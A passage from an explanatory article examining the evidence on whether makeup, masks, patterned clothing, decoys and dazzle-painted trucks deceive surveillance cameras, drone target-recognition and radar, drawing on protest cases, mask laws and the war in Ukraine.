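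The platform also gives a decoy more types of sensor to deceive. According to CSIS, US forces in the Middle East were feeding it data from 179 sources by 2024, and it can combine video with radar and intercepted signals. A plywood launcher that looks real on camera might be detected as fake by another sensor. People still review the software's labels on possible targets, but they may do so quickly. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the software in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If that is typical, a decoy that deceives the software may often get past the reviewer too.

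Putting this kind of software on the drone itself has been harder. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous US drones she investigated. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but they arrived late and were difficult to fit to different types of drone. Her account covers particular American programmes, and the Swedish test in January 2026 shows that a small drone can select a target under controlled conditions. But if a system often misses undisguised targets, it is hard to tell whether a disguise caused a miss.

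### Tests without public results

DARPA has also run programmes on deliberate deception. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) funded research on general defences and helped to produce public testing tools, including a set of photographs of printed patches in everyday scenes. These tools let researchers compare defences against the same attacks, but they do not test weapons. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is closer to a weapons test because it aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions to find out how vulnerable they are. Its findings about particular weapons will probably remain secret.

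No public trial has tested patches, makeup or camouflage against a working police camera network or a fielded weapon. The 2025 face-detection study comes closest to a police trial because it used a commercial surveillance camera, but it tested the camera at close range and without a watchlist or officers. The drones in the umbrella study usually follow people from no more than about 20 metres away. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a zoom camera that can read number plates from about 250 metres. At that range, a pattern tested at 20 metres might be invisible to the tracker or work quite differently.

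British Transport Police could run a proper trial fairly cheaply by asking the volunteers who already test their cameras to walk past again in makeup, masks and patterned clothing, and publishing the number of alerts for each. An army could similarly fly its own drones at painted and unpainted trucks on a test range, though it would have less reason to publish the results.

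## What is known from protests and policing

Protests supply very little of the evidence that product trials lack, even though demonstrators wear disguises in front of police who have good reason to identify them. Reporters have described masks, lasers and painted faces in detail, but nobody measured whether the disguises worked in any of the best-known cases, and the police rarely disclosed what software they were running.

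### Umbrellas and lasers in Hong Kong

During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators dressed in black, covered their faces and carried umbrellas. Macau Daily Times' *Portraits of masked protesters* describes the outfits as protection from tear gas, rubber bullets and identification. A 22-year-old volunteer first aider told CNN that she hid herself in case a camera caught her. She feared the police might blame her for a crime she had not committed, or trace her online and put her friends and family at risk.

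The public did not know what the cameras could do. Fortune (2019) reports that protesters increasingly suspected the police of using face recognition to make arrests, and that the police had denied requests for information about it. Reason (2019) credits umbrellas and lasers with keeping protesters "safer from retribution" but gives no figures.

In BuzzFeed News' *Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops*, Sam Samuels, a surveillance specialist and former British police officer, says that a laser could damage a camera's chip, but that the beams were more likely just making it hard for police to take clear photographs. A popular tweet instead presented the lasers as a weapon against Chinese artificial intelligence.

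Most of these tactics blocked or disabled the camera rather than deceiving a model. An umbrella in front of the lens blocks the view for both the software and a guard watching the screen. Protesters also painted over cameras, smashed them and cut down some of the city's "smart" lampposts. These methods made sense for people who knew nothing about the software, because they work regardless of which model it uses.

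Hong Kong police had arrested more than 2,000 people by October 2019, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters*. That total can't show whether the umbrellas worked, because it includes people whom officers caught on the street. Privacy International was concerned that face recognition would let police find other protesters later, when the crowd no longer protected them.

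### Painted faces in Moscow

The Moscow Times (2020) reported in February that Moscow's face recognition network had grown from 1,500 cameras in 2017 to more than 100,000. A group of artists and activists called Sledui ("Follow") responded by painting their faces with bright, asymmetric shapes and thick black marks.

The activists who wore face paint to protest facial recognition in Moscow did not expect the paint to protect them much. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Activists Protest Widespread Facial Recognition With Face Paint* (2020) reports that the group's main goal was to make discontent with the cameras visible. One of its leaders, the artist Katrin Nenasheva, wrote that makeup would protect people "for a few minutes" and called it a symbol of disobedience.

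On February 9, several members of the group met at noon beside the presidential administration building to paint their faces before a march. Police detained them in less than 20 minutes, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Anti-Surveillance Activists Detained At Moscow Protest*. The group then cancelled a lecture on how to apply the paint, which was planned for that afternoon.

The arrests don't show whether the makeup worked against face recognition, though they are sometimes described as a failure of the makeup. Officers saw a group with painted faces outside one of the most closely guarded buildings in Russia and did not need software to notice them.

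Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) reports that in April 2021 Moscow police used face recognition to identify protesters at a peaceful rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, then visited dozens of them at home. Natalia Zviagina, who ran Amnesty's Moscow office, said the main risk used to be a beating or arrest at the rally, but now protesters who got home safely could expect the police at any point.

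This is good evidence that there was a working system to evade. If a few hundred of the marchers had painted their faces, a count of how many painted and unpainted marchers the police visited would have been the first real field measurement of dazzle makeup, but nobody seems to have made one.

### Makeup in London and the United States

The Moscow group took its idea from a project in London, probably the Dazzle Club. The club's four artists wore anti-surveillance makeup between 2019 and 2021 to protest against the city's many cameras, but published accounts give little detail. L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* mentions the makeup but doesn't record any police response or test. The peace camp against the 2025 London arms fair is even less useful as a case, because Dazed illustrates its article on the makeup with photographs from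 the camp but reports nothing about cameras, arrests or results.

Instructions for CV Dazzle makeup also spread on American social media in 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Digital Trends reported that police forces and the FBI were asking the public for footage of the protests, so the makeup would have had to work on a stranger's phone video as well as on police cameras. Rachel White, a software engineer who advised protesters, recommended ordinary masks and sunglasses because "we don't know for sure what the police are using". The Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas for a similar reason.

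The makeup tutorials returned in 2025 with the protests against immigration raids. L.A. Taco says the makeup probably doesn't work, partly because police software can use other clues, such as clothes, tattoos and the way someone walks. It adds that the loud designs make wearers stand out in a crowd and might make them a target. At one of these protests, a police officer in Los Angeles told people, possibly as a bluff, that he had them all on camera and would come to their houses.

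### When the police never call

The most encouraging story about makeup comes from the artist Michelle Tylicki, who told Dazed that more than ten years ago she joined a few thousand climate activists in occupying an open-cast coal mine. Some of them wore anti-surveillance makeup. Police took mugshots when they removed the activists, but Tylicki said she had not heard from the police since.

The makeup may have worked, but hearing nothing from the police would be weak evidence of that if they pursued few activists anyway. Suppose they would have pursued only two in every 100, even with a clear photograph of each. An activist would then have had a 98% chance of hearing nothing if the makeup did nothing, and a 100% chance if it worked perfectly. The evidence would be much stronger if the police had traced nearly everyone who came with a bare face, but Tylicki's account does not include that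 comparison.

Stories like hers also reach reporters selectively. An activist can credit her makeup if police never contact her. If they do, she can't easily find out how they got her name. Someone may have recognised her or given her name to the police. US immigration agencies can also buy phone location data and look up car number plates (Laperruque, 2026, *How ICE Will Spy On Protesters*). Even a visit from the police is therefore weak evidence that a disguise failed.

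Conspicuousness is easier to judge because it does not depend on unknown software. Bright geometric makeup draws attention, and so does covering one's face beside a police camera. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a man in London who hid his face to avoid a scan. The camera presumably got no usable image, so he avoided recognition, but officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order.

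### An agent with a phone

Unlike street cameras, which record people at whatever distance and angle they pass, a phone app called Mobile Fortify lets agents photograph someone's face at close range and search for it in government databases. Agents of two US immigration agencies, ICE and Customs and Border Protection, have used the app since 2025. Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters & Immigrants* (2026) puts the number of stored images at 200 million. It also cites a lawsuit filed by Illinois and Chicago in January 2026, which alleges that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

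Most of the conditions that help a disguise are absent when an agent photographs someone face to face. The agent is close and can choose the angle, wait for better light and retake a failed picture. Even the computed makeup that worked well in the corridor experiment would be much less useful, because the agent could wipe it off or order its removal.

Refusing a face scan can make matters worse. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Democracy Now! that agents seized an ACLU client, Mubashir Khalif Hussen, a 20-year-old US citizen in Minnesota, on the street and refused to look at his passport card. They drove him to a federal building seven miles away and insisted on scanning his face despite his resistance. They released him only after the scan, once he had persuaded them to look at the card. This is the ACLU's account of its own client's case, but Laperruque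 also warns that refusing to show one's face may lead an agent to escalate.

Evading recognition in such a stop does not necessarily mean escaping, because an agent who gets no match from Mobile Fortify still has the person in front of him and may treat the missing record as a reason to detain them. By contrast, someone whom a London camera fails to match walks on without any officer knowing.

A wrong match could be worse. According to Laperruque, the app returns a single match without a confidence rating, whereas standard practice is to return several candidates. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, cites reports that ICE can treat the result as definitive proof of immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. Makeup that lowers the score of the wearer's own photograph might make a stranger's the top match, and the agent would have no score showing how weak it was.

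As a rough guide, at London's rate of about one false alert per five billion comparisons, a search of 200 million images would return a stranger for about 4% of undisguised people whose own photograph was not in the databases. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because the app uses different software on hurried street photographs and its threshold is not public.

It is also unclear how often agents use face recognition on people who film or protest against them. Wessler said in January 2026 that he did not know. Laperruque cites a New York Times report that agents scanned more than half a dozen activists in Minnesota that month. According to EPIC's description of the app's privacy assessment, nobody can opt out, and the agency keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens. A disguise that works once may therefore only postpone a match, because the agency can search the stored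 picture again with better software.

### Clothing sold as protection

Companies also sell clothing designed to defeat surveillance. Some of it has patterns meant to make software label the wearer as an animal or an object, and some reflects infrared light to hide the face from certain cameras, according to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*. In August 2026, Ravenscroft's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* introduced one designer's shirt as something that "cannot be detected using AI video systems". No experiment described so far supports a claim that broad.

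Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, judges that the patterns on such clothing confuse only certain systems and that it works better as a statement about privacy than as protection.

The only independent test of these products seems to be Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. The reviewer set up an Imou consumer security camera to alert her phone when it detected a human. She walked past it first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. The camera did not detect her in any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing or Yelo Pomelo. A pair of infrared-blocking glasses did not prevent the alert, but they stopped her iPhone from recognising her.

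She then tried the garments against a second system, a model trained to recognise human body positions, and they failed, which fits the laboratory results on transfer. The reviewer did not report the number of walks or test an ordinary shirt with a busy pattern, so the special designs may have contributed little to the success against the Imou camera. A home camera may also ignore doubtful detections to avoid nuisance alerts, which would make it easier to fool than a police system.

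The Italian company Cap_able sells knitwear that costs up to $770 as a defence against face recognition. According to Mozilla Foundation, the company tests it with the object detector YOLO, but hiding a body from YOLO still leaves the face open to recognition. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the Russian face recognition company NtechLab says its software works on people wearing the garments. NtechLab has an interest in saying so, but it could be right even if Cap_able's tests are accurate.

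In August 2026, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called adversarial clothing "mostly security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them (Schneier 2026, *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*). He argues that there is no reason to trust the clothing without serious testing, and that even a product that passed a test might stop working when the facial recognition software changed. He worries that people will mistakenly rely on these products.

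Schneier also quotes a commentator named Bell, who agrees that none of the products is "tried and tested" and that many surveillance systems can cope with some resistance. But Bell values the clothing even if it fails, because it is "a visible sign of resistance" and lets consumers make a statement together. Rachele Didero, who founded Cap_able, and other sellers also want to raise awareness. Adam Harvey still encourages people to experiment with dazzle makeup.

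Schneier and Bell largely agree about the facts but have different buyers in mind. Someone who wears the shirt to a gallery opening to start a conversation loses nothing if a camera detects her, but someone with an uncertain immigration status who wears it to a protest, believing the advertisement, could lose a great deal. Both buyers read the same description, so Bell's defence works only if sellers tell customers plainly that the shirt may not hide them. Sellers who advertise "cannot be detected" are telling them the opposite. The shirt's visible message of resistance to surveillance also brings back the problem of attention, since a nearby officer can see from it who is trying to avoid the camera.

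### Laws against covered faces

Governments have responded to masks mainly by banning them at protests, which requires no improvement in facial recognition software. Hong Kong did this during the protests in October 2019, citing public danger in its announcement, *Anti-mask law gazetted* (2019). The ban let police charge masked protesters on the spot, without first identifying them or linking them to any other offence.

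Hong Kong's High Court ruled in November 2019 that the ban on face coverings restricted fundamental rights more than was reasonably necessary, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong court rules face mask ban unconstitutional* (2019). The city's highest court later upheld the ban, according to Human Rights Pulse's *Hong Kong’s Highest Court Upholds Ban on Face-Coverings*. In March 2023, the security secretary, Tang Ping-keung, told lawmakers the government needed to keep the ban for the time being. *Face covering regulation explained* (2023) reports that he also had to explain how the ban fitted with the city's public health rules requiring masks.

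England and Wales followed in 2026. The Crime and Policing Act received royal assent on April 29, according to the government's page *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and its protest provisions came into force on June 29. The details in the table come from the Hong Kong Government's *Prohibition on Face Covering Regulation* (2019), the British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) and the campaign group Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

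| | Hong Kong | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 5, 2019 | June 29, 2026 |
| What people may not wear | A mask or other article, including paint, that is likely to prevent identification | An item that conceals their own or another person's identity |
| Where | Public meetings and marches, and unlawful or unauthorised assemblies | An area that police have designated because of a protest |
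| Maximum penalty | One year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000 | One month in prison, a fine of £1,000, or both |
| Exemptions | Health, religion, safety at work or another reasonable excuse | Health, religion or work |

Hong Kong's definition includes paint, so dazzle makeup could count. The regulation does not specify whether the paint must be likely to prevent identification by a person or by software. A defendant who wore one of the 2010 looks could reasonably argue that it prevents neither. It is unclear whether makeup is an "item" under the British law. A patterned shirt probably falls outside both laws because it leaves the face bare.

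Police in both places can also order people to uncover their faces. In Hong Kong, an officer may stop anyone in a public place whose face covering seems likely to prevent identification, and may remove it by force if the person refuses. Refusing can lead to six months in prison. In England and Wales, an older power, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, lets officers in a designated area demand the removal of a face covering and seize it. The government argued that people could still take off a mask when told to, walk away and put it back on, so the new law makes wearing the mask itself an offence.

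An inspector can designate an area if he reasonably believes that a protest may take place there, that it is likely to involve offences, and that a designation would help prevent or control them. The maximum period is 24 hours according to Liberty and 48 according to the government's factsheet, perhaps because police can extend a designation. Liberty warns that, despite the exemptions, police could arrest someone in a medical mask or a niqab and leave her to explain her reasons afterwards.

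Kent Police soon used the new power to ban people from concealing their identities in much of Dover for 24 hours from 9am on July 25, 2026, because of planned protests. Anyone covering their face without a legitimate reason had to uncover it or risk arrest. Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police authorised powers under the same act for events on October 25.

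The law also lets the British Transport Police and the Ministry of Defence Police order people to remove face coverings, according to Byline Times' *Masks, Flares and Climbing Statues* (2026). If British Transport Police ran a face recognition camera at a station during a protest and could use the removal power there, officers could make people show their faces to it, and how well the software recognises masked faces would matter very little.

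While Parliament was debating the bill in January 2026, a member of the House of Lords objected that it would stop people from hiding their faces at protests but do nothing to control the cameras (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The speaker overstated the case by calling face recognition "totally unregulated", since the Court of Appeal had already tested its use in South Wales against privacy, data protection and equality law. Whetton (2025) argues in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* that the offence may conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression and assembly.

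The United States has no single rule on wearing masks in public. Laperruque notes that a number of states and cities restrict it. He considers these laws constitutionally suspect, but a protester may still be cited or arrested before a court strikes them down. Someone who covers her face to block Mobile Fortify may therefore give local police a reason to stop her.

### Number plates

Drivers have even fewer ways to avoid surveillance. US immigration agencies use automatic readers that log every passing number plate, alert agents to vehicles on a watchlist, and in some cases flag unusual patterns of travel. Laperruque offers advice on phones and faces but almost none on plates, because drivers may not lawfully obscure them. People may cover their faces for medical or religious reasons, but a driver has few innocent reasons to cover a plate, since its purpose is to identify the car.

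Agents have also used license plates without any automatic reader, and a face mask does not protect a driver against this. Several people who observed ICE operations said that agents had photographed or checked their plates and later appeared at their homes. In Maine, a masked agent photographed the plate of a woman who was filming him and told her that she was going into "a nice little database".

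## What is known from the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine film their strikes and publish the footage, so the record of the war is much fuller than that of any protest. The footage usually shows what a drone hit, but seldom whether a person, a radar or software picked the target. In the best-documented cases, the decoys deceived people or radar.

### Wooden launchers and inflatable tanks

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine was using HIMARS, a US-made truck-mounted rocket launcher, to destroy Russian ammunition depots and supply hubs from 50 miles away. Russia's defence minister ordered his generals to make such launchers a priority target. Ukraine also put out wooden copies, and The Washington Post reported that August that they could be indistinguishable from real launchers when viewed through a Russian drone's camera. The drones sent the copies' locations to ships in the Black Sea. Within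 a few weeks the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, and Ukraine expanded production of the copies.

The figure of ten comes from one anonymous Ukrainian official, who had reason to want Russia to doubt its own targeting. It is still plausible, because Russian crews were under orders to find these launchers and had an incentive to report them. The account does not mention target-recognition software. The decoys only had to fool the people watching the drone video until a ship fired.

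Viktor Talanov, who used to design bouncy castles, makes inflatable versions of tanks and rocket launchers. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a video, released by Russia, of a drone homing in on one of his inflatables, which looks like a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher. Soldiers can set up most of his decoys in minutes and move them afterwards, which makes them more realistic. The decoys also contain a heat source so that they look realistic in infrared images.

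Ukraine uses soldiers to make its decoys of the Patriot, its main defence against ballistic missiles, look operational. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers deployed in support of Ukraine, write for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a team stays near each decoy and moves the fake radar and launchers around. After a strike, the team tends to the damage, and seeing this makes the Russians more confident that they hit a genuine target. Real Patriot crews help by transmitting as little as possible, since a silent decoy then looks like a well-run battery.

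The decoys are painted wood and metal with parts from broken equipment. They would not fool anyone up close, but they can work because jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones that send back low-resolution video. Decoys of this quality might do much worse against an army with better cameras, though Alexander and Burlison argue that even a stronger opponent would face jamming and a shortage of analysts. They also want the US Army to give its own Patriot units decoys and the authority to use them, so they are advocating a policy as well as reporting on decoys.

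### More kills than launchers

Much of the evidence for these decoys comes from inflated Russian claims of hits. By August 2022, the United States had sent Ukraine 16 HIMARS, but a US diplomat told The Washington Post that Russia had claimed to have hit more than that. Russian officials claimed to have hit at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Alexander and Burlison say Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October.

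Russia's counts of destroyed weapons are unreliable, and decoys are one likely reason among several. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought the decoys might well explain the inflated HIMARS claims, because Russians who believe they hit a HIMARS will say so. Two units may also report the same strike, a near miss may look like a hit, and a ministry may make numbers up. A Patriot battery has several launchers and a radar, so a press release could report a hit on one component as "a Patriot destroyed".

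Such counts can be far off even when the side making them is trying to be accurate, as happened in Kosovo in 1999. Yugoslav forces used mock tanks against NATO aircraft. When the bombing ended in June, the Pentagon said NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO then sent a team to inspect the sites, and in September it reduced the figure to 93. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators who searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter had found 14 destroyed tanks.

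NATO stood by the higher number, which counted strikes supported by cockpit video, witnesses and other evidence. It argued that the Yugoslav army had removed wrecks before anyone could inspect them. The real total is still in dispute. The gap between 120 and 14 also includes misses, double counting and tanks that crews later repaired or removed, so it does not measure how well the mock tanks worked.

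The correction was possible because investigators could inspect the wrecks on the ground and see whether they were made of steel or wood. In Ukraine, a side that fires at a decoy behind enemy lines usually can't do this, and the decoy's owner doesn't want to correct the mistake. The HIMARS claims were easier to check because the Pentagon knew how many launchers it had supplied and said it could account for all of them.

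### How drone crews learn to spot a fake

In January 2026, a BM-35 drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, flew 200 kilometres to an air base near Kropyvnytskyi and struck a decoy F-16 fighter. Some Russians cheered the strike, but the drone's video showed that the air intake had the wrong shape and the wings drooped, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16*. Rubicon conceded that it had hit a dummy.

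Signs that the target was a decoy were visible in the video feed before the drone hit. The video doesn't show whether the pilot missed them or noticed them and struck anyway, perhaps because the drone had flown a long way and he had no better target. If he noticed them, the decoy would have deceived whoever sent the drone but not the pilot.

Alexander and Burlison describe similar clues in footage of a strike on a Patriot decoy. Russian military bloggers who re-examined the footage noticed the wrong type of generator, interceptors that seemed to be wooden, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck up to the wrecked radar. By then, the decoy had given the real battery time to fire or move.

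These reviews probably help the next crew, which now knows to check the intake and the generator. They help decoy makers just as much, because Russia publishes the footage and the bloggers publicly explain which details exposed the fake. Ukraine also has real F-16s that cannot fly, which the United States supplied for training ground crews. One of these parked on an airfield as a decoy would have the right intake and straight wings.

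Talanov argues that a decoy is useful even after the enemy recognises it. He told Forces News that drones have made fakes much easier to spot, but that a crew that knows about fakes will also hesitate over real launchers, particularly when decoys keep moving. This is plausible, and a ten-minute pause could save a launcher that is about to drive off. However, Talanov sells decoys, so he has an interest in saying that they help even when they fail to deceive. The claim can't be checked from public data, because there is no published figure for how often Russian crews have let a real target go because they took it for a decoy.

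### Drones that carry nothing

Russia used radar decoys early in the invasion. *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) describes devices, released in flight by Iskander ballistic missiles, that emitted radio signals to confuse radar and heat to attract interceptors.

The larger effort began late that year. In November 2024, the Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target* found that Russia had planned to send armed drones into Ukraine together with dozens of unarmed ones, some stuffed with rags or foam. By then, more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine were unarmed. One factory was making about 40 unarmed drones and about ten armed ones a day. Maurin, the former soldier who founded a decoy company, says the two main types of unarmed drone carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough for a small foam or wooden aircraft to pass for an armed Shahed, a long-range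 attack drone.

Colonel Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian Air Force told the Associated Press that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar." A soldier who had shot down about a dozen drones said his team learned what was inside one only after it fell. Ukraine therefore had to jam or shoot at every drone, although it knew that most were harmless.

Foam decoy drones are the best evidence from the war that false targets work on a large scale, because the side they are used against admits the effect. They deceive radar, which has almost nothing to do with machine vision. A radar return carries much less detail than a photograph, so it is far easier to imitate. A camera close enough to see the airframe might distinguish decoys from armed drones, but it could not see the difference that matters, the warhead inside.

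### What one exchange costs

Maurin puts the price of a decoy drone below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has since developed the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500. If Russia sent 50 decoys at $10,000 each, for $500,000 in all, and Ukraine used one interceptor on each, Ukraine would spend $15 million using cheap missiles, assuming a price of $300,000 each, or $125,000 using Stings.

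| Ukraine fires | Price of each | Spent on 50 decoys | Ukrainian dollars per Russian dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western missiles | $300,000 | $15 million | 30 |
| Sting drones | $2,500 | $125,000 | 0.25 |

Ukraine spends more than Russia when it shoots down decoys with missiles, but it could use up to four Stings on each decoy without doing so. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, describes the same shift across Ukraine's air defence, from severe financial imbalance early in the war to rough parity.

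A cheaper interceptor also makes it less important to know which drones are armed. If half of them are, and each armed drone would otherwise do D dollars' worth of damage, shooting at an unidentified drone pays when

0.5 × D > price of the interceptor

With a $300,000 missile, D has to exceed $600,000, so a commander might sensibly let a drone go if it were heading for an empty field or a shed. He can shoot at every drone if he has a Sting, because D then has to exceed only $5,000.

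These cost comparisons assume that every interceptor hits, and they omit the crews, the radars and the operators' time, which may run out before the money does. They also value a missile at its price, although Ukraine often cannot buy another one. The Associated Press reported that Russia often sent faster missiles close behind the drones, once the defences were exhausted, and that a decoy with a live camera could locate air defences in the last moments of its flight. For those reasons, a decoy could be worth sending even if it costs more than the Sting that destroys it.

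A similar calculation isn't possible for the wooden HIMARS because the officials who described them gave no price, though the wood was presumably cheap compared with a cruise missile. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, pointed out that, besides any savings, a Kalibr missile fired at a field is one that can't be used against a city.

### Tyres on bombers and dummies in trenches

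Far fewer cases involve attempts to deceive software that interprets images. The earliest dates from around August 2023, when Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, says his publication, The War Zone, was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored ones.

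In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when tyres are placed on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called it a classic unclassified example, which suggests that the US military knew of models failing in this way. Her claim is more believable because even a random roof pattern caused many misses in the laboratory tests on cars filmed from above. But Moore gave no failure rate and did not mention any weapon that had missed a bomber because of tyres.

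Her remark also concerned trained models, while the weapons Newdick describes compare the scene with a stored picture. The owner of such a missile might counter the tyres by loading a newer satellite picture that shows them, but a trained detector would need many such pictures.

In *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (November 2026), Miller reported that Russia was using mannequins as decoys. The article's summary says Russian AI systems mistook a mannequin for a soldier, but it presumably means Ukrainian systems. A uniformed mannequin in a trench is a traditional decoy, and a tired pilot watching poor video could mistake it for a man even without AI. Thermal cameras should be harder to fool. When Maurin watched a trench through one at night, the soldiers appeared as white silhouettes, which an unheated mannequin would not.

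### Striped trucks and the Hornet

The first pictures of Russian trucks with black-and-white or grey-and-white stripes spread at the end of May 2026. The white paint covered most of the outside of the trucks, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick compares the stripes to dazzle paint, which the British navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for German submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

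That winter, Ukraine had begun a campaign of drone attacks on supply roads far behind the front. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov described the campaign in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026). He said that soldiers carry supplies on their backs near the front. Farther away, supplies travel by car, then by truck, then by articulated lorry, so a drone destroys more cargo the deeper it flies. There is also more road to guard farther from the front. Ukrainian units divide the roads among themselves and send drones to hunt along their own sections.

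Many of these drones are Hornets, made by a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *American Hornet*, Shumlianskyi (2026) pieces together how they work, largely from Russian examinations of wreckage. The drone has two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one down, and its software labels detected objects on the screen before the operator picks a target. Russian sources also report that some drones missed during the automatic dive, and that there were experiments with a thermal camera in early 2026.

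Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre, gives a similar description in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He says the Hornet flies a set distance to a road, turns along it, switches on its recognition system and looks for the types of object in its database. He meant this to debunk talk of "smart AI", but it is a fair description of an object detector, the kind of system that unfamiliar paint might affect.

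Stripes could interfere at one point in this sequence, when the software searches the road and labels what it finds. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model learns in training which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. For Russian trucks, forest green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues, and white stripes cover much of the green. If the training data contains no dazzle pattern, De Cubber thinks the stripes "would certainly have an effect" on the detector.

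He also explains why the developer can't simply loosen the detector's criteria. The roads carry civilian traffic, and a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. A narrow definition of a military truck protects civilians, but it also makes military trucks easier to miss. Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026), from Russian state media, reports Kuzyakin's claim that the Hornet already confuses trucks with buses. Russia has an obvious interest in that claim, and Kuzyakin gives no error rate to check.

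At every other point, the stripes do little to protect the truck or make it easier to target. They do not fool a human operator, as Humphreys pointed out, and they will catch his eye sooner than green paint would. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. Once the operator has selected the truck, the strong contrast may make it easier for the tracker to follow.

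Thermal cameras would weaken the effect further, because ordinary paint probably does not hide the heat of an engine. In France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an analyst from RUSI, a British defence think tank, says whether the camouflage works depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

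### Paint against retraining

Humphreys expects any one pattern to work for only a short time. The developer would need to retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, he told RFE/RL, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". If so, the painter has the easier job, because repainting a truck takes an afternoon, while the developer has to find, label and test thousands of pictures of trucks that have only just appeared. Moore made a related point about aircraft, saying that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on a computer vision problem and gain little from it once a new pattern appeared.

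The developer's job may be easier than that. According to Shumlianskyi, Ukraine has flown Hornets since spring 2025, so it already has a great deal of footage of Russian roads, and each new flight can bring back more. Project Maven's engineers retrained their models overnight in 2022 when they had enough images. Newdick notes that developers can also train models in simulation. They could cover a digital model of a truck with thousands of random patterns, so that a new pattern on a real truck would look like another random variation. This should push the detector to rely on a truck's shape, which paint does not change.

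Civilian trucks have much the same shape as army trucks, so a detector that ignores paint altogether loses one way of telling them apart, and the human operator would have to make up for that. For now, the stripes themselves may distinguish army trucks, and Newdick suggests that developers could train drones to look for them. An army that stripes its trucks is therefore relying on the enemy to be slow to retrain its detectors. If the enemy retrains quickly, the stripes will make the trucks easier to identify as military.

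The striped and swirling black-and-white patterns seen on trucks are more likely the work of two workshops with the same idea than an original design and its replacement. Newdick's article of June 1, published within days of the first pictures, already shows both, with straight stripes on a KAMAZ truck and a swirling, leaf-like design on a Ural. Nobody could have retrained a drone fleet, put it into service and provoked a redesign in that time. RFE/RL reported that the swirling pattern had turned up after the zebra stripes and saw signs that this cycle had already begun, but that may be reading too much into a few photographs.

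Ukrainian officials have sounded confident when asked about the paint but have given no figures. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that his side was adapting. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026): "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." The Azov officer told Altman on June 9 that no Russian measure was effective yet, including the nets and the men with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads, and that Ukraine already had ways to counter the measures it expected next.

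All three would say this whether or not the stripes worked, because admitting that they did would encourage more Russian drivers to paint their trucks. Kolesnyk and Humphreys may also both be right. If Kolesnyk's pilots choose trucks by eye, stripes will not protect a truck from them, and his experience would not show whether stripes affect the software. Brave1's answer is more informative, because there would be little to adapt to if the camouflage had no effect, although a spokesman may say "adapting" out of habit.

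### No measured change in hit rates

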